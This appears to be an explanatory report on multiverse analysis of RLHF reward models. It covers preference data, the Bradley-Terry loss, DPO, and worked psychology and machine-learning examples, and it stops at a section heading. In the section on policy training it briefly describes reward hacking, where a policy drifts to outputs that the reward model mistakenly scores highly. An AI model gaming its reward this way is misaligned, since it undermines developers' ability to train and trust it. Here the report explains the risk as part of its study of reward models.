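# Multiverse analysis of reward models: how arbitrary pipeline choices change the values an AI system learns

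## What is a value-learning pipeline, and where does it leave room for arbitrary choices?

A value-learning AI system infers what people want or approve of from data about them, instead of following rules its developers wrote in advance. The best-documented way to build one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare responses to the same request. A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, learns from these comparisons to score any response by predicting how much people would prefer it. Developers then train the assistant to write responses with high scores.

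Each step requires decisions, many with several defensible options. Developers normally choose one option for each, train one reward model and report its accuracy. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, reruns a study under every reasonable combination of such decisions to see how much the result depends on them. Applying it to a reward model first requires identifying where in the pipeline developers make these decisions.

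### From prompts to preference data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI built InstructGPT, and later training methods built on it. OpenAI started with a collection of prompts, the questions and instructions that users type. Most came from its customers, and hired labellers wrote the rest. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and the developers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers.

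For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked four to nine responses by OpenAI's models from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36. Records of which response a labeller preferred, out of two or more, are called preference data.

### From preference data to a reward model

A reward model starts as a copy of an existing language model, its base model. The developers remove the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. Training then has to connect that number to the comparisons. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It treats every item as having a hidden strength and each human choice as a noisy sign of which strength is greater. For a prompt x,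 two responses y1 and y2, and a score r, it reads:

P(y2 preferred to y1) = σ(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores y2 at 1.5 and y1 at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 per cent of judgements will favour y2. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 would give about 95 per cent.

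The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, follows directly:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the preference data

In the example, the loss for the pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose y2 and 1.31 if the labeller chose y1. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change how well they fit the data, so someone has to decide where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero, while Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Comparing the raw scores of two reward models is of little use unless both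 use the same convention.

Reducing a preference to a single number is a larger simplification. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says this number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, and also reflects the labeller's culture and the interface on the screen. Labellers also disagree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs agreed about 73 per cent of the time. In a separate test, they split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent. Many different reward models could reach such figures and still score new inputs differently, which is called underspecification.

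### From a reward model to a policy

The policy is the model that answers users. It usually begins as the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and developers adjust it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the responses that the policy π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another; here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. With that value, the penalty for a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model is 0.02 × log(10), or about 0.05 points of reward.

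Without the penalty, the policy would drift toward responses unlike any that labellers had judged, where the reward model's errors are worst and it may score bad answers highly. Developers call this reward hacking. The penalty limits it but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, does not correct the reward model's errors.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a policy without a separate reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the underlying algebra in general form. The objective above has exactly one best policy for any reward, so one can work backwards from a policy to a reward: r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The c(x) term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The implicit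 reward of a response measures how much more likely training has made that response. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one implies a reward difference of 0.14, or a predicted preference of 53 per cent. A system trained with DPO therefore still learns a reward, and its developers face most of the same decisions about data and training.

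Current recipes are longer than this. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training. Some developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model, and automatic checks of mathematics or code supply much of the reward. Developers still rely on preference data for questions that have no correct answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

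### The choices, stage by stage

Few developers publish enough to show what they decided. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The closest is a series of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. The latest, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 comparisons. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 base models. The table compares their decisions with those of the other teams.

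| Pipeline choice | Options that developers and researchers have used |
|---|---|
| Prompt source | Ouyang and colleagues: customers' requests and labellers' own prompts. Wang and colleagues: two public collections of chatbot conversations |
| Response source | Ouyang and colleagues: the developer's own models. Wang and colleagues: 17 models from several companies |
| Labeller pool | Ouyang and colleagues: about 40 screened contractors. Wang and colleagues: over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Other datasets: the language model GPT-4 |
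| Rating scale | Ouyang and colleagues: a ranking of four to nine responses. Wang and colleagues: six steps without a tie. Lambert: five steps with a tie, or eight without |
| Ties | Ouyang and colleagues: labellers may declare them, developers discard them. Wang and colleagues: labellers may not declare them, but developers discard pairs whose average rounds to zero |
| Disagreement | Ouyang and colleagues: one labeller for most comparisons, so none is visible. Wang and colleagues: three to five labellers, then the average of the three closest judgements |
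| Filtering | Ouyang and colleagues: remove personal details and near-duplicate prompts. Wang and colleagues: remove unsafe content and pairs with large disagreement |
| Base model | Ouyang and colleagues: a version of GPT-3. Christian and colleagues: Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2. Ahrabian and colleagues: 40 models, among them Qwen2.5 |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry with a margin for strong preferences. Regression on separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity |
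| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | Ouyang and colleagues: 0.000009. Christian and colleagues: 0.00001. Ahrabian and colleagues: the best of ten values for each base model |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | Ouyang and colleagues: one. Christian and colleagues: two |
| Seed (the number that fixes the random parts of training) | Christian and colleagues: fixed in advance. Eisenstein and colleagues: five seeds for pretraining, with five for fine-tuning under each |

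Some of these choices look minor but can change which response wins a comparison, or whether the comparison is used at all. Suppose five people judge the same pair on the six-step scale of Wang and colleagues, which runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and has no zero. Their judgements are −3, −1, +1, +1 and +2. The rule in that dataset keeps the three judgements closest to each other, +1, +1 and +2, whose average rounds to +1, so the pair enters training as a win for the second response. Averaging all five gives zero, so the pair drops out. With one labeller per pair, the winner depends on which of the five happened to get the task.

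The choice of labelling company may also matter. Wang and colleagues hired Scale AI for their general, scientific and programming prompts and another firm, Translated, for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's labellers mostly called one response clearly better, while the judgements from Translated clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. The programming prompts came from that same collection, but Scale AI's labellers still mostly called one response clearly better. This slightly favours the first explanation, though judging code is quite different from judging an answer in Korean.

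### Reasons, habits and moral decisions

Some pipeline choices have technical reasons that another team could check. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion because the larger one used a lot of compute and was sometimes unstable in training. They stopped after one epoch because further passes made the model fit its training data too closely and predict new comparisons less accurately. Lambert reports that training for one epoch is now the most common practice.

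Other choices have no such reason. The same project used a version of GPT-3 with extra training on public language tasks as its base model "mostly for historical reasons", according to Ouyang and colleagues, and two other starting points gave similar results. Changing the learning rate by up to half also made little difference. Nobody has a reason to prefer one random seed to another. These choices are arbitrary, meaning that each has several defensible options and no good reason to pick among them, although where the category ends is open to dispute. People can also choose out of habit rather than for a good reason. Ahrabian and colleagues found in December 2024 that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, were built on models from the Llama 3 family, yet other base models of similar size scored up to 14 per cent higher.

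In these reports, "similar results" means similar performance. Two reward models can predict held-out comparisons equally well and still differ on the few prompts that call for a moral or political judgement, because those prompts may barely affect average accuracy. A choice that does not affect accuracy may therefore still affect the values a model learns.

Other decisions determine whose preferences count. These are moral decisions, however technical they look, so they need a justification that the choice of a random seed does not. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their system follows the preferences of labellers who lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of customers from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The instructions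 also contained a moral ranking. Labellers were to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and to do the reverse in the final evaluation.

A single decision can be both technical and moral. Discarding ties is reasonable because the Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner and a loser, but the discarded pairs include those on which people were evenly split. Wang and colleagues remove pairs with large disagreement because they judge that the task was too subjective or that labellers had missed something, but careful people can also disagree this much about a divisive question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filter is partly responsible for the high agreement they report, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

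### Learned values

In this report, "learned values" means what a trained reward model scores higher or lower on a stated set of inputs. The term does not imply anything about the model's inner states. Christian and colleagues, for example, recorded how reward models ranked possible one-word answers to 54 variants of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" If one model scores words about friendship higher than words about achievement and another does the reverse, their learned values differ on that set of prompts.

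People supply the comparisons a reward model learns from, and developers decide nearly everything else in the table. Studying a single reward model cannot show how much of what it rewards comes from those comparisons and how much from choices nobody argued for, because it results from only one combination of options. Ten choices with three options each would allow 59,049 combinations.

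## How do multiverse analysis and specification curves work?

Psychologists ran into the same problem when analysing data. After collecting people's answers, a researcher decides whom to exclude, how to combine several questions into one score, where to divide a scale into groups and which statistical model to fit. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011. Researchers who use multiverse analysis, or the closely related specification-curve analysis, call each complete combination of decisions a universe.

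### The garden of forking paths

Most of the results below include a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Testing for an effect that doesn't exist therefore carries a 5 per cent chance of a false positive with one analysis, and a 64 per cent chance of at least one with 20 independent analyses.

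Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that the problem can arise even when nobody tries 20 analyses. A researcher may run a single analysis that seemed natural given the data, but other data would have made a different analysis seem natural. Gelman and Loken called this branching set of possible analyses a "garden of forking paths". *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, gives an example in which three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two estimation methods lead to 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible answers to one question. Researchers usually report one of them, and they rarely correct for tests they could have run but did not.

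Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data, stops researchers from adapting their choices to the results, but they still don't learn what the other 35 analyses would have found.

### One study in 120 universes

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 by reanalysing data from Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had asked whether fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religious and political attitudes. In Study 1, 275 women answered three questions about religion, gave the start dates of their last two periods and described their relationship status. Durante and colleagues classified each woman as high or low fertility based on her cycle day, and as single or in a relationship. Single women reported being less religious at high fertility than at low fertility, while women in relationships reported being more religious.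 This interaction, meaning that the effect of fertility depended on relationship status, had a p-value of 0.012.

To reach that result, Durante and colleagues made five processing choices for which Steegen and colleagues found other reasonable options. Where possible, Steegen and colleagues took these options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, so they are hard to dismiss as eccentric.

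| Processing choice | Original option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle days that count as high and low fertility | High: 7–14. Low: 17–25 | Four other divisions, such as high 9–17 and low 18–25 |
| Estimate of the next period's start, used to find the cycle day | Last start date plus the cycle length computed from the last two dates | Last start date plus the woman's own estimate of her usual cycle length. In Study 2 only: the date she expects |
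| Women "dating or involved with only one partner" | Single | In a relationship, or left out |
| Irregular cycles | Keep everyone | Keep only computed lengths of 25–35 days, or only reported lengths of 25–35 days |
| Uncertainty about dates | Keep everyone | Leave out women unsure of at least one date |

Study 1 had no question about the expected date of the next period, so the options multiply to 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Some of these are inconsistent, because it makes little sense to exclude women for an irregular computed cycle length and then estimate their next period from the length they reported, or to do the reverse. Each of these two mismatches fixes the options for two of the choices and leaves 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations of the other three. Removing these 60 combinations leaves 120 universes. Study 2, with 502 women, included that question, so it has 5 × 3 × 3 × 3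 × 2 = 270 combinations, and removing the same 60 leaves 210.

Steegen and colleagues then ran the original statistical test in every universe. Study 2 also covered political attitudes and whether participants would choose Barack Obama or Mitt Romney when voting and when donating money.

| Outcome | Original p-value of the interaction | Universes with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, Study 1 | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6 per cent) |
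| Religiosity, Study 2 | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42 per cent) |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 8 per cent of 210 |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49 per cent of 210 |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46 per cent of 210 |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57 per cent of 210 |

In Study 1 the p-values were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. If fertility had no effect, about 5 per cent of the 120 universes, or six, would be significant on average. Seven were, including the published analysis. Steegen and colleagues concluded that the finding was too fragile to take seriously.

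For the outcomes near 50 per cent, they laid out all 210 p-values in a grid to find the choices responsible. The result for social attitudes depended mostly on how they classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". It was significant in nearly every universe that counted these women as single and in none that counted them as being in a relationship. No single choice dominated for voting preference, but leaving out women who were unsure of their dates, and keeping every other original choice, raised the p-value from 0.004 to 0.11.

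However, a higher p-value does not necessarily mean a smaller effect. Stricter exclusions leave fewer women in the sample, which makes the same difference between groups less likely to be significant. Some universes with p-values above 0.05 may therefore contain the original effect measured with less data. Steegen and colleagues treat the non-significant results as a sign of uncertainty and do not claim to have shown that fertility has no effect.

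Steegen and colleagues also did not say what share of universes must be significant for a finding to count as robust. Readers have to argue about the options, and a good argument or better measurement can remove some of them. If the questionnaire had separated casual dating from a steady relationship, nobody would have had to decide where the ambiguous group belonged, and the two multiverses would have shrunk to 40 and 70 universes. Steegen and colleagues call this "deflating the multiverse".

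### Reading a specification curve

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar method that varies the statistical model as well as the data processing. They also plotted the size of the effect in each universe to avoid relying on p-values alone. They call a universe a specification, and include it if it is consistent with the theory under test, they expect it to be statistically valid, and it is not redundant. For example, taking the logarithm of x + 1 and of x + 1.1 gives practically the same analysis twice, so only one belongs in the set.

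A specification curve plot has two panels. The upper panel shows the estimate from each universe as a dot, ordered from smallest on the left to largest on the right. The lower panel has a row for every option, with a mark under each dot whose universe used that option. Marks spread evenly along a row mean the option made little difference, while marks bunched at the left or right end mean it lowered or raised the estimate.

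*Specification Curve Analysis*, a tutorial by HBS RCS, a research computing group at Harvard Business School, uses a small example to estimate how much more foreign cars cost than domestic ones in American data from 1978. The regression can include or omit each of fuel economy, boot space, weight and length, and it can treat headroom in three ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 universes. The estimates range from 312 to 3,711 dollars. On the curve, the 24 lowest estimates all omit weight and the 24 highest all include it. Grouping the universes by whether they include weight and length gives the following ranges, each from 12 universes.

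| | Length left out | Length included |
|---|---|---|
| Weight left out | 312 to 1,887 dollars | 2,196 to 2,827 dollars |
| Weight included | 3,117 to 3,711 dollars | 3,072 to 3,580 dollars |

Including length raises the estimate a good deal when the model omits weight, but hardly changes it when the model includes weight. Someone who started from a model with weight and varied one choice at a time would conclude that length does not matter. Running all the combinations exposes such dependencies. The example is imperfect because the price gap between cars of equal weight is arguably a different quantity from the gap between all cars, and critics object to putting such non-equivalent specifications on one curve.

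### The hurricane names

Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a disputed finding. Jung and colleagues had reported in 2014 that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find these storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal printed four critical letters, each proposing a different way to analyse the data.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five major decisions: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which type of regression to use, what form the effect should take and which other variables to control for. The supplement to the published 2020 version of Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification curve analysis* explains the options. Jung and colleagues had left out the two deadliest hurricanes, Katrina with 1,833 deaths and Audrey with 416. One could instead keep both, drop only Katrina, or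 drop both along with up to three of the most destructive remaining storms. Jung and colleagues had used ratings of femininity on an 11-point scale, but one could also divide the names into male and female. They had tested whether the effect of a name grows with the damage a storm causes, but their hypothesis could also mean that feminine names lead to more deaths in general.

The working paper combined such options into 1,728 specifications. Of these, 1,704 estimated more deaths for feminine names, as predicted. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 were statistically significant. The lower panel showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices, such as ignoring the year, using the logarithm of damage and fitting an ordinary linear regression.

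The curve also helped with the dispute in the letters. Some critics rejected the choice of storms and others the treatment of damage. More computation cannot settle these disagreements, because they are about what counts as a valid analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues found that they did not need to be settled in this case, because even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant.

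### Testing a whole curve

The hurricane curve is hard to judge by eye. If 1,704 of 1,728 estimates point the same way, that sounds like strong evidence, while 37 significant results sound like very little. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore asked how unusual the entire curve would be if names had no effect. Because hurricanes receive their names more or less at random, they could answer this with a permutation test:

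1. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes, leaving each storm's deaths, damage, year and wind speed as they were. Any real link between names and deaths is now gone.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, which gives one curve for a world without an effect.
3. Repeat this 500 times, for a total of 864,000 regressions.
4. Reduce each curve to a single number, such as the median estimate, and count how many shuffled curves have a number at least as extreme as that of the real curve. Their share is the p-value.

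Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 produced at least 37 significant results, so the p-value for that count is 425/500, or 0.85. The agreement in sign across nearly all specifications was not statistically significant either, with a p-value of 0.156.

Ordinary formulas for combining tests would have given misleading results here because they assume the tests are independent, and specifications that use the same data are not. If the storms with feminine names include a few deadly ones by chance, hundreds of similar regressions will all reflect that coincidence. One can work out how large the error may be from *Inference with specification curve analysis*, an example that comes with specr, an R package for running specification curves. The developers shuffled a dataset so that no effect remained, ran 24 specifications, and combined the results by Stouffer's method, which adds up the z-values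 (each estimate's distance from zero in standard errors) and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tests. The result was −5.32. A value that far from zero would occur about once in ten million tries if the 24 tests were independent, but it occurred 13 per cent of the time in resampled data with no effect.

The working paper applied three test statistics to two more findings, both from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs, some under distinctively Black names. The first finding was that employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often, and the second was that these applicants seemed to gain less from a better CV. Combining two types of regression, three samples and 15 measures of CV quality gave 90 specifications for each finding.

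| Finding | Median estimate | Share with the predicted sign | Share with the predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
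| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The lower rate of calls is robust, the hurricane effect is not, and the finding about better CVs lies in between, since only the test of the median passes the usual significance threshold. Agreement in sign is a weak test throughout. Even when all 90 estimates have the same sign, the p-value is 0.125, because this also happened in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets and Simonsohn and colleagues count exact ties as half. The 2020 article replaced this test with Stouffer's method and kept the other two. Having three tests to choose from gives researchers another degree of freedom, so they should choose before they see the results.

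The permutation test assumes that any hurricane could have received any name. This is not quite true of the full dataset, because until 1979 all the storms had names of one gender. Shuffling names between storms from before and after that change breaks a real link between name and year. The assumption is safe for the job applications, since Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names themselves.

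When the variable of interest was not randomly assigned, shuffling it would also destroy its real relationships with the controls. The specr package therefore uses another procedure described in the 2020 article. For each specification, it subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome, so that the effect in the altered data is exactly zero. It then draws rows at random with replacement and refits every model on the same rows, which preserves the dependence between specifications. The procedure is easy to implement incorrectly, and an early version of specr fitted the models on too many rows and produced p-values that were too small.

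Resampling also protects against some faulty specifications. In a simulation for the 2020 article, Simonsohn and colleagues generated data with no effect and analysed them with a type of regression whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression on its own gave a false positive more than 40 per cent of the time, while the joint tests had a false positive rate at or slightly above the intended 5 per cent.

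A significant joint test means that the results as a whole are hard to reconcile with an effect of zero in every specification, but it does not identify the specifications in which the effect is real. A later approach, post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA), addresses this. According to Short and colleagues, Girardi and colleagues proposed it in 2024. PIMA randomly flips the signs of the data points' contributions to the test to build its comparison. It limits the chance of even one false positive across all universes, so researchers can look at the results, pick out particular universes and still make valid claims about them.

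### Vibration of effects and many-analyst studies

Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis differ mainly in their plots and in the joint test. Short and colleagues propose calling both "multiverse analysis". Two other methods are less similar to these.

In 2008, Ioannidis used the phrase "vibration of effects" to describe how much an estimate changes under alternative analyses. Studies of this kind mostly vary the structure of the statistical model, especially the control variables, and compare how well the models fit. They focus less on data processing, where all five choices in the fertility study arose.

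In a many-analyst study, several researchers receive the same data and question, and each submits the one analysis they consider best. The largest such project so far, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It covered one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, and 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five per claim. About 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34 per cent within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. The figure was 44 per cent for experiments and 28 per cent for observational studies, which usually leave more choices to the analyst. Analysts who rated their own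 statistical expertise highly were no closer to the original results than the others.

The project measured how much the choices of real analysts differ. A multiverse analysis cannot measure this, because it includes combinations of choices that perhaps nobody would pick. But two analysts usually differ in several choices at once, and one of them may have made a mistake, so it is difficult to trace a disagreement to its cause. Comparing reward models from different developers has the same problem. A multiverse analysis avoids it because it contains pairs of universes that differ in only one choice.

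### Current recommended practice

Short and colleagues divide the work into five steps. Researchers first decide which stages of the study to vary and which result to track. Then they define the multiverse, compute it, plot it and interpret it.

Researchers exercise most of their judgement when they define the multiverse. They can collect options from a systematic review of the literature, a panel of experts or a many-analyst study. An option is defensible if it could pass peer review in a paper that reported only one analysis. Two defensible options may not work together, so Short and colleagues want researchers to check whole combinations and record the reason for every exclusion. Steegen and colleagues removed 60 combinations after such a check. The order of the processing steps can also matter, in which case each defensible order forms its own universe.

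They also recommend preregistering the multiverse. Even when the plan is to run every combination of options, someone has to choose which options to include. A researcher who has seen the results could leave out an inconvenient option or add several that favour the preferred conclusion.

Computing a multiverse takes little time for simple statistics. For example, specr fitted 24 specifications to 1,000 resampled datasets in about two seconds. When the multiverse is too large to run in full, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of a few thousand specifications, and Short and colleagues describe machine-learning methods that predict the remaining results from those already computed. These shortcuts matter more for reward models, because each universe requires training a model.

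Short and colleagues warn against reading the share of universes with a significant result as a probability. Donation preference gave a significant result in 57 per cent of universes, but this does not mean the effect is 57 per cent likely to be real. The share depends on which options the researchers listed, and adding a few more fertility windows could change it without any new information about the women. Steegen and colleagues were a little more permissive, suggesting that one could average the p-values across universes and treat the result as the p-value of an imaginary study that picks its options at random. That reading makes sense only if all the options are about equally plausible, which they argued was true in their own example.

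Agreement across universes can mislead in a similar way. Two exclusion rules may remove almost the same people, so analyses that look separate use nearly identical data. If 80 of 100 universes use practically the same data, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single result. Short and colleagues advise researchers to measure and report how similar the processed datasets are.

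## What have multiverse analyses of other machine-learning systems found?

Researchers first applied multiverse analysis to machine learning in 2022 and had to adapt it. A universe is usually a newly trained model instead of a quick reanalysis of the same data, and training can take hours or weeks on expensive hardware. Many choices are also continuous, such as a learning rate between 0.0001 and 1, so researchers cannot list every option. The result is a property of a model, such as its accuracy or how evenly its errors fall on different groups, instead of a p-value. Researchers therefore mostly ask how widely that property varies and which choices cause the variation.

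### Mapping a continuous multiverse

One of the first applications concerned a dispute about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an old and simple optimiser, produced more accurate models than newer ones such as Adam. In 2021, Cooper, Lu and colleagues repeated one of these experiments for *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* and found that the result depended on which settings they tuned. SGD did best when they tried several learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam that most people ignore, all the optimisers did about equally well. Statistical tests did not reveal this problem, because they were applied only to results from the chosen range of settings.

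Two searches can show that a conclusion is able to flip, but they don't show where in the range it flips. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, set out to map the whole range, and introduced multiverse analysis to the field in doing so. Their method starts from a search space, which is the set of reasonable choices, and an evaluation function, which is the number to record for each combination. It then has four steps:

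1. Train models at a few dozen points spread evenly over the search space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the result at any untried point from the results nearby and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It serves as a cheap surrogate for the multiverse.
3. Find the new points that would most reduce the surrogate's total uncertainty across the search space, and train models there.
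4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle the question.

In the third step, ordinary tuning instead picks the points most likely to give the best model. Bell and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classifier that labels tissue samples as benign or malignant, giving each approach 23 further points. Tuning found one region of good settings. Exploration showed that this region was part of a long plateau, on which one setting could take any value as long as the other changed with it. The researchers then randomly assigned the samples to a "majority" and a "minority" and found that the gap in outcomes between these groups varied along the plateau. Because the groups were artificial, the example is not evidence of real discrimination, but it illustrates how two developers could tune for accuracy and get models that perform equally well but differ in how they treat groups.

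To examine the optimiser dispute, Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and epsilon, trained an image classifier with each optimiser at each combination, and recorded the difference in accuracy. SGD was more accurate across a wide band of learning rates starting at about 0.001. Adam was more accurate below that band and at the top of the range, where the surrogate's predictions were less certain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variance and epsilon for almost none.

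They also tested whether the two settings interact, by fitting two versions of the surrogate. In the additive version each setting makes its own separate contribution, while in the shared version the effect of one can depend on the other. The Bayes factor compares them:

K = P(results | additive version) / P(results | shared version)

Here K was 2,635, which means that the results were 2,635 times as probable under the version without an interaction.

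This does not quite contradict Cooper and colleagues, who compared each optimiser at its best settings. Bell and colleagues gave both optimisers the same learning rate at every point. Since optimisers can work best at different learning rates, a comparison at a shared rate will depend heavily on that rate. The choice of evaluation function therefore partly determined which setting would look important.

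### When two settings only matter together

The second study by Bell and colleagues examined batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment. Several teams had reported that models trained with large batches do worse on new data, and others had found ways to avoid the problem. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192 and also varied the learning rate, across three model architectures and three image datasets.

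Learning rate and batch size each seemed to matter little when considered separately, with correlations with test accuracy of 0.08 and −0.2. Batch size alone accounted for about 0.02 of the variance and learning rate for 0.03, but these figures rose to 0.15 and 0.19 when their interactions were included. On two of the three datasets, the surrogate showed a plateau where accuracy held steady as long as batch size and learning rate rose together, and accuracy dropped if either was too large for the other. A team that raised only the batch size would therefore see lower accuracy, while a team that raised both would not, which may explain much of the disagreement.

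The formal evidence for this interaction is weak. The results were only 1.7 times as probable with an interaction as without one (K = 0.58), and leaving out the third dataset raised this to 2.9 times. Of 224 runs, 9 failed to converge, and Bell and colleagues discarded another 115 because the model had not reached 99 per cent accuracy on its own training data, a threshold that could have been different. That left 100 models. On the third dataset, no model that passed the threshold classified more than 1 per cent of new images correctly, which is probably why the choice of dataset accounted for 83 per cent of the variance.

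Bell and colleagues trained one model per point, so their analysis cannot separate the effect of a setting at that point from the effect of the random seed. They suggest extending the surrogate to help decide whether to repeat a run at an old point or try a new one. The whole project used 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about 775 dollars, which was cheap only because the models were small.

### Nine design choices and one fairness score

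Developers already watch accuracy closely, and they can check it against correct answers. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied whether a model makes the same kinds of error equally often for different racial groups, which developers can more easily overlook. Their models used census survey data to predict whether Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. An agency might use such predictions to decide whom to help.

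They measured fairness by the equalised odds difference, which compares racial groups on the share of insured people the model correctly identifies and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either share. It ranges from 0, which is perfectly fair by this measure, to 1, which is as unfair as possible. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80 per cent of insured people in one group and 60 per cent in another, and wrongly labels 30 and 25 per cent of the uninsured as insured. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the score is 0.20.

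Study 1 covered nine design choices, most of which developers make without considering alternatives.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Predictors | All, all but race, all but sex, or all but both |
| Racial groups in the training data | Keep all, drop the smallest, drop the two smallest, keep only the two largest, or drop "some other race" |
| Age | Exact, ten-year bands, three equal-sized groups, or four |
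| Income | Exact, bands of 10,000 dollars, three equal-sized groups, or four |
| Scale of numerical variables | Original or standardised |
| Coding of ordered categories | A separate column for each category, or one column of numbers |
| Type of model | Logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting, or elastic net |
| Split into training and test data | Fully random, or balanced by insurance status, by race, or by both |
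| Cutoff for predicting "insured" | A score of at least 0.5, all but the lowest 10 per cent of scores, or all but the lowest 25 per cent |

These options combine into 61,440 universes. Their fairness scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1 and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19). Some of the good scores may come from useless models, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap between groups and scores a perfect 0. At least one universe produced a model that correctly identified no insured people. A multiverse analysis of trained models therefore needs a minimum performance standard, or useless models will widen the range of results.

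### Dividing up the variance
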